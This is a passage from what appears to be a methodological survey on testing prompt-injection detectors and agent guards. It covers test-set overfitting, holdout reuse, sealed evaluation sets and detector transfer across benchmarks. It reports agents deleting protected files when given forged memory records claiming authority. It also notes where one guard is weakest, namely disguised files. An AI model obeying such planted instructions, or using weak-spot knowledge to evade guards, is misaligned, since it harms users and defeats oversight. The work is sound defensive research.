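The first label is only partly right. The guard was "unfitted" in that it did not yet contain the five rules, but Hegelich and colleagues designed both the fixtures and the guards from one catalogue of 20 attack types, so the two probably share any gaps in the catalogue. The 93.9% mostly measures how completely the code implements the team's own catalogue.

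The preprint also says the first run took place after "removing all fixture-tag shortcuts", which implies that earlier code had used tags attached to the test cases. Real attacks would carry no such tags, so the team was right to remove the shortcuts, and it checked that the remaining code did not read the tags or the correct answers. But the phrase also suggests that the guard and the fixtures had already developed side by side, and the preprint does not report how often the team had run the fixtures before. "Our own cases, before the last repairs" would be a safer label for that run.

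A third score, 127 of 132, counts the three printed commands as contained because they could not have done any harm. That is probably correct, but the team worked it out only after seeing which attacks got through, and the preprint does not say whether any of the 124 blocked attacks were equally harmless. Checking every attack in the same way and dropping the harmless ones from the set would be fairer. If only these three turned out to be harmless, the score would be 124 of 129, or 96.1%. The preprint also does not explain how five rules aimed at the other five misses led the guard to block these three as well.

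The earlier score, 124 of 132, is fairer for comparing defences. A simple list of forbidden text patterns blocked 58 of the same attacks, but nobody added patterns for the 74 it missed. With enough patterns, the list could also have blocked all 132, though perhaps with more false alarms. Comparing 124 with 58 still favours ActiveSecHarness, because its builders wrote the cases, but neither defence had just been given rules for the attacks it missed.

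The first run also shows where the guard is weak. The guard caught all 22 network attacks but only 18 of the 22 that used disguised files and archives, which accounted for half of its misses. Someone looking for a new way past it would do well to start with files. The scores after the repairs no longer show this weakness, because every category is at 100%.

### Parallax: only the last score

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, describes a guard that went through a similar loop but reports only the end of it. The guard has up to four stages, in this order: fixed rules, a pair of detectors (a list of patterns and a trained classifier), a language model that judges doubtful calls, and a person. Fokou fed 280 self-written harmful tool calls straight into the guard, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. With the default settings, the guard blocked 277 of them (98.9%) and none of 50 harmless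 actions. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280, but also 18 of the 50 harmless actions, an FPR of 36%.

The original policy did worse than the published version. Testing showed that it had no rules to protect credential files, system paths or the agent's own files. Fokou added these rules, along with 17 patterns for command-line attacks, and then obtained the published results. The final pattern list has 37 entries, so if those include the 17 new patterns, nearly half the list was added in response to testing. The paper gives no score from before the changes, so a reader can't tell how much worse the original policy did.

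Tuning may have affected the false-positive rate too. The default settings switch the trained classifier off for seven kinds of action on which it raised too many false alarms. Under the strictest settings, 14 of the 18 wrongly blocked actions were classifier errors on file writes, file deletions, emails and web requests, all among those seven kinds. If Fokou chose the exemptions by looking at the same 50 actions, then the default settings' 0 false positives out of 50 is also a conformance result. The other four errors came from the language model, which handles those actions the same way under both settings. Fokou attributes them to variation between runs, so another run with the default settings might also have blocked a few harmless actions.

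Fokou argues that security policies are normally refined in this way, and that the work's contribution is the boundary at which a policy takes effect. That is a fair argument for the engineering, because the boundary may be valuable whatever the first policy scored. But the 98.9% measures the boundary and the refined policy together, and the testing shaped the policy. Fokou also notes that targeted rules or better instructions for the language model could fix each of the three remaining misses. Adding them would probably raise the default score from 277 to 280 out of 280, but the new score would be even less informative about unseen attacks.

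### What reusing a test set does to a score

Statisticians have studied the same problem in settings where nobody writes rules for individual cases. A holdout set, data kept back from training, gives a fair estimate of a model's accuracy as long as the model does not depend on that set. If analysts use holdout results to choose their next step, the model becomes dependent on the holdout set, even if they never train on it.

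Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled every record at random, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They used half of the records for training and held out the rest. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, combined 500 of the strongest into a classifier, and measured its accuracy on the holdout set at over 63%. The analyst had used the holdout set both to choose attributes and to score the classifier, which is a fairly ordinary practice.

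Dwork and colleagues also provide a way to bound the damage. Suppose that everything the developers have learned from a test set fits into *k* bits. Then there are at most 2^*k* different guards that they could build in response. If the score of any one guard, fixed in advance, would be misleading with probability at most β, the score of the guard they actually build is misleading with probability at most

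$$2^k \beta.$$

For 200 attacks drawn independently at random, a standard inequality limits the chance that a fixed guard's score is off by more than ten percentage points to

$$2e^{-2 \times 0.1^2 \times 200} = 2e^{-4} \approx 3.7\%.$$

If the developers learn only whether an earlier version passed some threshold, there are two possible answers, and the limit doubles from 3.7% to about 7.3%. If they learn its exact score, there are 201 possible answers, and the limit goes above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. If they learn which ten calls got through, there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible answers. These are worst-case limits, and the real error may be far smaller. However, a team that wrote its own attacks did not draw them at random, so the 3.7% limit never applied to its results.

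Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, through which the analyst checks results against the holdout set. If a result on the training data roughly matches the holdout result, the analyst learns only that it matches. Otherwise the analyst receives the holdout result with random noise added, which uses up part of a limited budget. In the experiment on noise, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. It is of limited use for a guard because it requires many independent samples and hides the individual misses, which a security team most needs to see. Such a team is better off studying one test set freely and leaving another alone.

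Scores alone can reveal enough about a test set for someone to overfit to it. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) examines machine-learning competitions in which entrants submit predicted labels and see their score on a public leaderboard. It describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the data. The entrant submits many random sets of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. The sets kept agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With *n* hidden labels and *k* submissions, the leaderboard score rises above 50% by at least an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*). In the paper's simulation, the public leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels, and the final entry did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

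The Ladder mechanism publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. This hides small lucky gains, so entrants cannot build on them.

The harm can be slight in real competitions. When Blum and Hardt analysed 1,785 submissions to a contest run by Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, the public and private scores agreed to within normal random variation. Their suggested explanation is that entrants who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new entry is clearly better than their last one are in effect already following the Ladder's rule. This result applies less well to developers who repair a guard, because they read each failed case and write a rule for it.

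### Why the good news from ImageNet may not carry over

The best-known reason for optimism about heavily used test sets comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test images and scored existing models on them. Accuracy fell, but the models' ranking changed little. When a model counted as right if the correct label was among its five best guesses, the top 11 models lost between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points on one of the new sets, and none moved by more than one place. The size of the drop depends on how the researchers selected the new images. But if models had improved over the years mainly by fitting quirks of the old test set, the ranking would probably have changed much more.

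A guard may hold up less well. The new photographs were meant to resemble the old ones, whereas attackers change their methods in response to a guard. Image researchers also improved general learning methods instead of writing a rule for each photograph their model got wrong.

A stable ranking helps someone choose between two classifiers, and it might help someone choose between two guards, but the buyer of a guard also needs to know whether the better one is good enough. Suppose two guards block 99% and 97% of the attacks in an old set but 60% and 50% in a new one. The ranking is unchanged, but the better guard lets through 40% of the new attacks.

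### Checking a finished defence for fitting

Even after developers have repaired a defence, a tester can often estimate the missing first score. The code's version history shows which rules the developers added after the first run, so the tester can remove them and run the test set again. Fokou released the test cases and the program that runs them, so anyone who can identify the later rules and the 17 added patterns could do this for Parallax.

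The tester can also write close variants of the repaired cases. For ActiveSecHarness, these might include a Mac program disguised as a data file instead of a Python file, an active script in another document format, and an unquoted password for a different cloud provider. If the guard catches the original cases but misses the variants, the repairs were narrow. If it catches both, the repairs are probably sound, although the tester has checked only areas where the developers already knew of a weakness.

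Another check is to rename everything that identifies a test case, including its number, tags, file name and any source label. The guard's decisions should not change. This would expose shortcuts like the one Hegelich and colleagues removed and the "POISONED" label that helped the trust score in TriShieldRAG. For a learned defence, the tester should also check whether the training data contained the benchmark's attacks.

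### Freezing the defence and sealing the set

It is easier to prevent the problem than to reconstruct it afterwards. The order of the steps matters, because each one protects the next.

1. Split the attacks by template before writing the guard, and keep closely related templates together. Three of the misses in ActiveSecHarness were scripts hidden in different file formats. If one of these had been in the development set and another in the held-out set, a repair for the first might well have caught the second, and the held-out score would have looked better than it should.
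2. Freeze the defence. This covers the rules, model weights, prompts and thresholds, along with any exemptions like those in Parallax. Freeze the scoring rule at the same time.
3. Seal the held-out set. Somebody outside the development team should keep it, and the team should publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short string computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character.
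4. Run the set once. Decide beforehand what will happen to crashes, timeouts and unclear answers, because these decisions are hard to make fairly once the score is known.
5. Log every later change to the guard, with its date and the case that prompted it. The old score belongs to the unchanged guard.
6. Replace the set once a developer has read its misses. The old cases can join the regression suite, where they remain useful, but the next claim about unseen attacks requires new ones.

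Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, gives a detailed example of such a plan in practice. The study tested language models rather than a finished guard, but the method is the same. Leong wanted to know how often an agent deletes files because a forged record in its memory claims the authority to order it. GPT-5.1 generated 50 forged records, and Leong's program hashed them and tested each one ten times on 15 models before anyone had read them. Leong had fixed the models, the number of trials and the analysis in advance.

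Leong states that this was "not a formal preregistration". Generation and testing ran in a single automated session, and Leong did not deposit the hash with an independent party beforehand. The hash can therefore show that a set of prompts is the one behind the results, but it cannot rule out that the researcher tried several sets first and published the most convenient. Leong claims only that the procedure guards against picking individual prompts. Outsiders also cannot yet compare the prompts with the hash, because the current version of the paper does not include its data.

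Leong checked the log and found that all 500 trials of one model, GPT-5.5, had failed with a technical error but had been recorded as trials in which the model deleted nothing. Uncorrected, these errors would have counted as evidence of good behaviour. Without them, the locked run contained 132 deletions in 7,000 valid trials, or 1.89%. Leong later ran GPT-5.5 again with a different setting and found no deletions. Leong reports the combined figure of 132 in 7,500 (1.76%) but marks the new trials as a later repair, so readers can see which part of the result the plan covers.

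Fixing a scoring rule in advance does not make it a good rule. In a separate experiment with 29 models, Leong had decided to count a deletion only if the command named the protected folder. Many agents instead deleted the folder above it, which on a real computer would normally destroy the protected folder too. The average deletion rate was 1.21% under the original rule and 12.9% when these deletions also counted. Leong chose the second rule after seeing the data, which is normally a reason for suspicion, but that rule is closer to what a user would care about. Leong publishes both figures and says which rule came first, and a team that finds a fault in its own frozen rule should do the same.

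A sealed set still comes from only one source. In a later comparison, Leong gave the same models forged records written by GPT-5.1 and by a Claude model, in the same message format. GPT-4.1-mini deleted the files in 28.8% of trials with the GPT-5.1 records and in 5.6% with the Claude records. The two generators received different instructions, so the gap does not show that one of them is the better attacker. But a tester who followed all the rules above and sealed only the Claude set would have judged GPT-4.1-mini much more favourably.

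The team with the 200 attack calls did none of this, and it cannot turn those calls into a held-out set now. It can still publish its first score, 190 out of 200, which is more informative than the later 200 out of 200. If the rules added in between only made the guard refuse more calls, the first score is also a cautious estimate of how the repaired guard will do on attacks of the same kind. Both scores cover only the 20 harmful actions that the team thought of. If the team never considered calendars, neither score indicates whether the guard would block an attempt to make the agent share the user's calendar with a stranger.

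## Testing a learned defence on attack collections it has not seen

A sealed test set is of little use if its attacks closely resemble those in the training data. Keeping all attacks built from the same template on the same side of the split removes one kind of resemblance, but a learned defence can also learn to recognise the type of attack, its author's habits or the formatting of a dataset.

### Seven ways to hold attacks out

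A good score on held-out attacks can have several explanations, and each way of holding attacks out rules out a different one. The designs below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What the tester holds out | What a good score rules out | What the test may still share with training |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | The detector memorised individual examples | Templates, sources and formatting |
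| A template and all its variants | It memorised that template's wording | The type of attack and its author's habits |
| A family of attacks | It recognises only the families in its training data | The dataset's style and formatting |
| A whole dataset | It recognises that dataset's style | Methods common to several datasets |
| Everything by certain authors | It learned one group's habits | Ideas that were already public |
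| Attacks published after training ended | It saw these attacks in training, even by accident | Old tricks that new attacks reuse |
| Inputs from the deployed system | Its success depends on a benchmark's format | The attack texts, if the tester borrows them |

Even a random split has to keep close copies together. Shire and Kim (2026) put every paraphrase and disguised version of a prompt on the same side of the split as the original in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors.

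The order is only approximate because a tester can define a family narrowly or broadly. If the tester removes one type of attack from a single dataset, the detector still learns that dataset's formatting from the remaining examples. Removing that type from every dataset is usually stricter than leaving out one dataset, because the detector then has no examples of the type to learn from.

Publication dates are especially useful when a developer keeps the training data secret. Zhuowen Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, prompted the language model Llama-3.1-8B to detect attacks from AgentDojo, the office-task framework that CAISI used. The model's training data ends in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo came out, so it cannot have memorised the attacks.

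### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a test's design changes the score. The study combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included jailbreaks, plain requests for harmful material, attempts to extract a password, and injections hidden in emails and tool results. The main detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each of a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt).

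Fomin's main measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(S_{\text{attack}} > S_{\text{harmless}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{attack}} = S_{\text{harmless}}).$$

An AUC of 1 means that every attack scores above every harmless input, and 0.5 is what random scores would achieve.

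Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing. The second method, leave-one-dataset-out, trains on all the datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats the process for each dataset. (Fomin merged two very similar datasets, which left 17 rounds.)

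With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when it had never seen the test dataset. A random harmless prompt therefore outscored a random attack about 0.4% of the time in the first test and 8.8% in the second. Across four language models, the pooled AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher under cross-validation than on unseen datasets. The official test sets that came with six of the datasets did not show this gap. The AUC on them was 0.997 because they came from the same sources as the training data.

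The size of the drop varied widely. On the jayavibhav dataset, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set and 69.1% when Fomin left the whole dataset out of training. On the SafeGuard dataset, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Results also depended on the underlying model. The probes on Llama and a small Qwen model both scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, but the Llama probe caught 98.9% of attacks from InjecAgent, a collection of instructions planted in tool responses, while the Qwen probe caught none.

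Pooling may exaggerate the drop somewhat, because a different probe scores each left-out dataset and the probes' scores may not be on the same scale. AUCs computed within a single dataset avoid this problem, but they too fell as low as 0.655, on a collection called BIPIA. At least some of the loss is therefore a real failure to tell attacks from harmless text.

One likely explanation is that the probes learned to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so a classifier could correctly label an email as harmless just by recognising that it came from the Enron company archive. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the dataset each prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

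To look for such shortcuts, Fomin broke the activations into more interpretable features and checked how far each feature's weight depended on any one dataset. If feature *j* has weight *w*ⱼ in the full classifier and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ when dataset *i* is absent, its retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A retention near 1 means the feature remains about as useful whichever dataset is left out. In the Llama classifier, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights had a retention below 0.5. One kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out.

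Removing all 14 of these features changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for the loss, and Fomin does not claim that the 14 caused the inflated scores. Fomin also tried removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. That raised accuracy on one left-out set of malicious emails by 21.4 points, lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4 points, and made the overall result slightly worse. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack. None of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried closed the gap.

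Holding out a single dataset can also be a poor test if the training data includes one that closely resembles it. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of plain requests for harmful material. When Fomin left out one at a time, the probe classified 71.1% of these requests correctly, but only 44.6% when both were left out. For jailbreaks and injections, removing the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one point more than removing single datasets. Testers should therefore check whether the training data contains a dataset very similar to the held-out one.

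### Choosing the threshold before the test

AUC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, but a deployed detector has to block or allow each one. It does this with a threshold, blocking any input that scores at or above it. A common way to compare detectors is to choose the threshold *t* that gives a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%, and report the share of attacks above it:

$$P(S_{\text{harmless}} \ge t) = 0.01, \qquad \text{detection rate} = P(S_{\text{attack}} \ge t).$$

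A detector's false positive rate (FPR) has to be low because attacks are normally rare. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 98% of attacks with an FPR of 1%. It catches 98 attacks and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. Shire and Kim make the same calculation for their best detector. They find that 89% of its alarms are correct when one input in ten is an attack, but only 7% are correct when one in a thousand is.

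A high AUC does not guarantee good detection at a low false positive rate (FPR). In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained detectors on three public datasets and tested them on three other collections. On a collection whose harmless prompts deliberately contained suspicious words, a simple classifier based on word frequencies had an AUC of 0.92 but caught only 23% of the attacks at 1% FPR.

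On this collection, that simple classifier still had the best macro-F1, which averages performance on attacks and harmless prompts. A fine-tuned language model did best on the first collection and a hybrid detector on the third. The ready-made scanner in LLM Guard, a commercial-style security toolkit, caught no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate on the collection with suspicious words, but on the third collection it had a higher detection rate than any detector Akinrele and Gowda compared it with.

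Detection rates at a fixed false positive rate can still be too favourable, because researchers often choose the threshold using the harmless examples in the test set itself. The result shows that a suitable threshold exists, but a developer who has to choose one before deployment may not find it.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) chose thresholds for three released detectors before testing them on other collections. Each detector's threshold was set to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one public collection, then kept the same for all the others. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 40% of the harmless emails and tables in BIPIA and 46% of a set of harmless prompts containing trigger words. Across detectors and attack collections, the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The highest miss rate was for hidden instructions that changed the form of the answer, for instance by asking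 for it in a cipher or another language.

A threshold can also end up too strict. Biswas used a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge and set its threshold the same way. On the same hidden instructions, its AUC was 0.909, but it missed 80.5% of them. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents when the intended rate was 1%, so a lower threshold would probably have caught more attacks without exceeding that rate. Changing the threshold would not have been enough for ProtectAI v2, because its AUC was 0.424, which means harmless documents tended to score higher than the attacks.

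A developer needs only harmless inputs to set a threshold for a given false positive rate (FPR). They can collect these from the system they want to protect, set the threshold on one batch and check the FPR on another before running any attacks. If they choose the threshold after seeing which attacks get through, they have fitted it to the test data. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so choosing a separate threshold for each test set could improve the scores considerably.

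### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool outputs

Fomin trained the probes specially for the study, whereas Zhuowen Liu asked whether public benchmark scores predict how well a released detector will work inside an agent. Liu compared 15 detectors on BIPIA, which hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions, and on tool outputs from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. The latter simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

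Zhuowen Liu collected harmless outputs with a clean replay. AgentDojo and τ-bench both come with a correct sequence of tool calls for each task. A program made those calls in an environment with no attacks and recorded what the tools returned. No language model took part, so the outputs did not depend on a model's choices. The replay produced 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench.

The program then planted attacks in the environment and repeated the same calls. It labelled an output injected if the output differed from its clean version, and harmless otherwise. An earlier attempt had instead searched each output for the attack text. This failed because AgentDojo rearranges line breaks when it formats tool outputs, so the search found no exact match for one multi-line attack and labelled every output containing it harmless. A detector that caught this attack would have appeared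 to raise false alarms.

The table shows six of the 15 detectors. The detection rates use the threshold that gives 1% FPR on each benchmark, and the false-alarm rates use each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
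| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 11.0% |

PIGuard ranked first of the 15 detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Zhuowen Liu compared the full rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of detector pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, so barely more than half of the 105 pairs were in the same order on both. Between the two agent benchmarks it was 0.28, which means roughly 64% of pairs were in the same order.

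Neither correlation was statistically significant, but with only 15 detectors, a moderate true correlation could easily be missed. Even so, the individual reversals are large enough to matter to a buyer. Prismor caught 72.2% of attacks on AgentDojo but only 15.2% on τ-bench.

Swapping the attack templates within AgentDojo made much less difference. Zhuowen Liu repeated the test with five other templates, two of which were variants of one in the first set. All six detectors in the table did slightly better. For example, PIGuard rose from 2.1% to 7.9% and Horizon-Labs from 82.2% to 87.9%. A developer who had held out only templates would have missed the large changes that came with a new benchmark.

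False-alarm rates were more consistent between the agent benchmarks (Kendall's τ = 0.67), but a low rate on ordinary prose did not predict a low rate on agent outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in τ-bench. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change.

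These errors add up over a task, because an agent reads several outputs and one false alarm can stop the task. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes PIGuard miss most attacks. On the AgentDojo attack test, it caught 73.1% of injections at its default threshold, with a false positive rate of 20%. When Zhuowen Liu raised the threshold to bring that rate down to 1%, it caught 2.1%, so a developer could truthfully report either figure as PIGuard's detection rate.

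All these detection rates slightly favour the detectors, because Zhuowen Liu set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used to measure the FPR. The AgentDojo attack test had 585 harmless outputs, so an FPR of 1% allows only five false alarms, and a few odd outputs can determine the threshold. This happened with the Llama judge, which caught 55.3% of the attacks (95% interval 26.6% to 75.2%).

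### What the training data explains

Zhuowen Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for text from the benchmarks and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, such as emails with and without planted attacks. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half and none from the test half, so its developers had respected the official split.

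The 95.1% in the table covers only attacks from the test half. Across both halves, PIGuard scored 97.9%, so it did almost as well on attacks it had never seen as on those it had. This is weaker evidence of generalisation than most papers would treat it as, because the same group wrote both halves and inserted them into the same kinds of document, and 31% of BIPIA's clean emails also appeared in the training data. In 2025, Mozilla.ai concluded from BIPIA's email and table tasks that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. That conclusion was reasonable for BIPIA, but PIGuard's AgentDojo result shows that it is a poor guide to how well PIGuard works for agents.

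Of the 62 InjecAgent attacks that Zhuowen Liu planted in τ-bench, 53 had appeared in PIGuard's training data, but as short standalone prompts instead of text inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Training on the exact attack text gave no visible advantage once the surrounding text changed. Nine unseen attacks are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but a large one should have shown up.

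The Horizon-Labs detector shows the reverse pattern. Its developers released the script that assembles its training data, and Zhuowen Liu searched the five sources that contain injections in documents or tool responses. These sources contained no BIPIA attacks, AgentDojo templates or InjecAgent instructions, yet the detector led on both agent benchmarks. Zhuowen Liu attributes this to the form of its training inputs, which, like the benchmark inputs, were structured outputs with instructions planted in them.

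This explanation fits the two detectors whose data Zhuowen Liu could audit, but not every result. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent-style data, yet it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's attacks. Prismor and Prompt Guard 2 did well there although, according to their documentation, neither was trained on such data. Liu suggests that AgentDojo's attacks resemble the direct commands in Prismor's training data because they address the model openly and tell it to ignore its instructions. The detectors also differ in size, age and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training format. A firmer test would be to train two copies of one model on the same attack texts, one with the texts as standalone prompts and the other with them inside tool outputs.

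Searching for exact copies gives a lower bound on overlap, because it misses paraphrases and attacks made from the same template. A tester who finds no match should still ask how the developers collected or generated their training attacks.

### Holding out harmless inputs

A detector can fail on unfamiliar harmless text as well as on unseen attacks, which are what testers usually mean by held-out data. Shire and Kim collected 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts and model behaviour. They or their colleagues wrote 600 to resemble attacks, and the other 872 came from public collections of conversations and instructions. A second person checked a sample of 200 without seeing the original labels and in 199 cases agreed on whether the prompt was harmless.

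The best of the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained had an F1 score of 0.988 on the ordinary test set. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. This detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 48.1% of the purpose-written look-alikes and 31.4% of the look-alikes from public collections. When one prompt asked for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking, a simpler detector gave a 0.85 probability that the request was an attack.

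Shire and Kim chose these prompts because they are difficult, so the figures do not measure how many user messages a deployed detector would block. The figures matter most for products whose users regularly discuss security or write prompts.

The usual remedy for false alarms is to train the detector on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Shire and Kim added 419 such prompts to the training data and retrained the detector. False alarms fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the purpose-written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the prompts from public collections. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no clear difference. The added prompts resembled the purpose-written test prompts, so a team that wrote both its training examples and its test would have seen only the large drop. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples that resembled the public prompts, which might have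 worked better.

Changing the threshold did not solve the problem either. The detector was usually confident when it was wrong, and it gave nearly a third of the difficult prompts an attack probability of at least 0.9. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for all three detectors and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. The lowest average flagging rate any detector reached was 22.6%.

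False alarms also varied with the source of the public prompts. The detector flagged 37.0% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations that was not used in the detector's harmless training data. It flagged 18.3% and 4.7% of prompts from two collections that had supplied other prompts, in paraphrased form, for that data. Some of the difference comes from phrasing, since harmless prompts worded like commands caused many more false alarms. But prompts from LMSYS still caused more false alarms in a statistical model that adjusted for this phrasing.

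### When detection does transfer

Some detectors also work on new attack collections, and Horizon-Labs is the clearest example. It detected 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, with almost no false alarms, and the audit found no copied attacks. Different groups wrote the two benchmarks and the InjecAgent attacks planted in τ-bench, and the tool outputs came in different formats. In the table of hold-out designs, this counts as a test on unseen datasets by other authors, which is much more convincing than a random split.

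The test attacks still resembled the training data in that both were instructions planted in tool outputs. That similarity is reasonable for a detector meant to screen tool outputs, but it limits where the result applies. On BIPIA, Horizon-Labs caught 37.7% of the attacks. The perfect score on τ-bench also came from 62 attack instructions, all added to product names. A long command in a field that normally holds a few words may be easier to spot than the same command in a customer's review.

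Wolf Defender did nearly as well on the agent benchmarks, but it is harder to say how new the attacks were to it because its developers have not published its training data. They report testing it on a benchmark built from AgentDojo's attacks, and outsiders cannot check whether they also trained it on those attacks. Its 90.8% on τ-bench is therefore better evidence of transfer than its 73.8% on AgentDojo.

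Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out results also include some successes. The 96.7% accuracy on SafeGuard is encouraging because that dataset contains both attacks and harmless prompts. The 98.9% on InjecAgent is less so because every InjecAgent example is an attack, and the study's five wholly harmless datasets contain emails, questions and instructions, not conversations with tools. A probe that flagged every conversation involving a tool would have scored 100% on InjecAgent but been useless in an agent. A clean replay produces harmless outputs in the same format as the attacks, so it can test whether a probe makes this mistake.

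### Building a test from the system's own inputs

A team with a working agent can adapt Zhuowen Liu's method to its own tools. The team would run ordinary tasks in a copy of the system where it controls all the data, and record every tool output. It would then plant attacks, repeat the same calls and label the outputs that change. Real traffic would be more varied, but someone would have to check it for attacks before using it as harmless data.

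The team should plant attacks everywhere an outsider can write, such as email bodies, calendar descriptions, file names and product reviews. Zhuowen Liu used only one such place in τ-bench and acknowledges that another might have favoured different detectors. Detection can also depend heavily on the surrounding text. Biswas gave ProtectAI v2 a set of mildly worded injected instructions, first on their own and then inside ordinary documents. The average attack probability it assigned fell from 0.523 to 0.070, so a test using only the bare instructions would have greatly overstated how well the detector screens documents.

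The detector should also receive each input in the form it will have in deployment, because a different format or label can make the estimated false-alarm rate very inaccurate. When Zhuowen Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false-alarm rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate hardly changed. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and marking τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" reduced its false-alarm rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

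The attacks should come from several collections by different authors and have different goals. In BIPIA, the hardest attacks to detect were harmless requests unrelated to the user's task. No detector caught more than 39% of them except PIGuard, which had been trained on BIPIA inputs. Shared platforms such as PIArena, which Fomin describes as a unified and extensible system for evaluating prompt-injection defences, may reduce the work of running many collections. But attacks from published collections were not written to get past the detector being tested, so Zhuowen Liu treats detection rates on them as upper bounds on performance against an attacker who adapts.

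The team should report results separately for each collection and each place where it planted attacks. Fomin's main Llama probe, for example, averaged 81.8% accuracy on datasets left out of its training, but it caught only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

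## Testing against attackers who adapt to the defence

An attack can be new to a defence and still be easy to stop, because its author was trying to beat a different system. The Horizon-Labs detector caught 82.2% of the injections planted in AgentDojo. That test did not include an adaptive attacker, who would have studied the 17.8% that got through and written more like them.

Attacks are much less effective against systems they were not made for. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, saved 62 successful sequences of inputs and replayed them. The sequences worked again in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% against the other two. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4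 in only 6 of 114. A defence can therefore look strong because it was tested only on attacks made for weaker systems.

A fixed attack can be too weak to show whether a defence works. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack on an agent built on GPT-5 Mini, its success rate was 0%, with or without a defence. Someone could have added a useless filter to that agent and truthfully reported that no attack succeeded. An adaptive attack on the same agent without a defence succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

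### The attack loop

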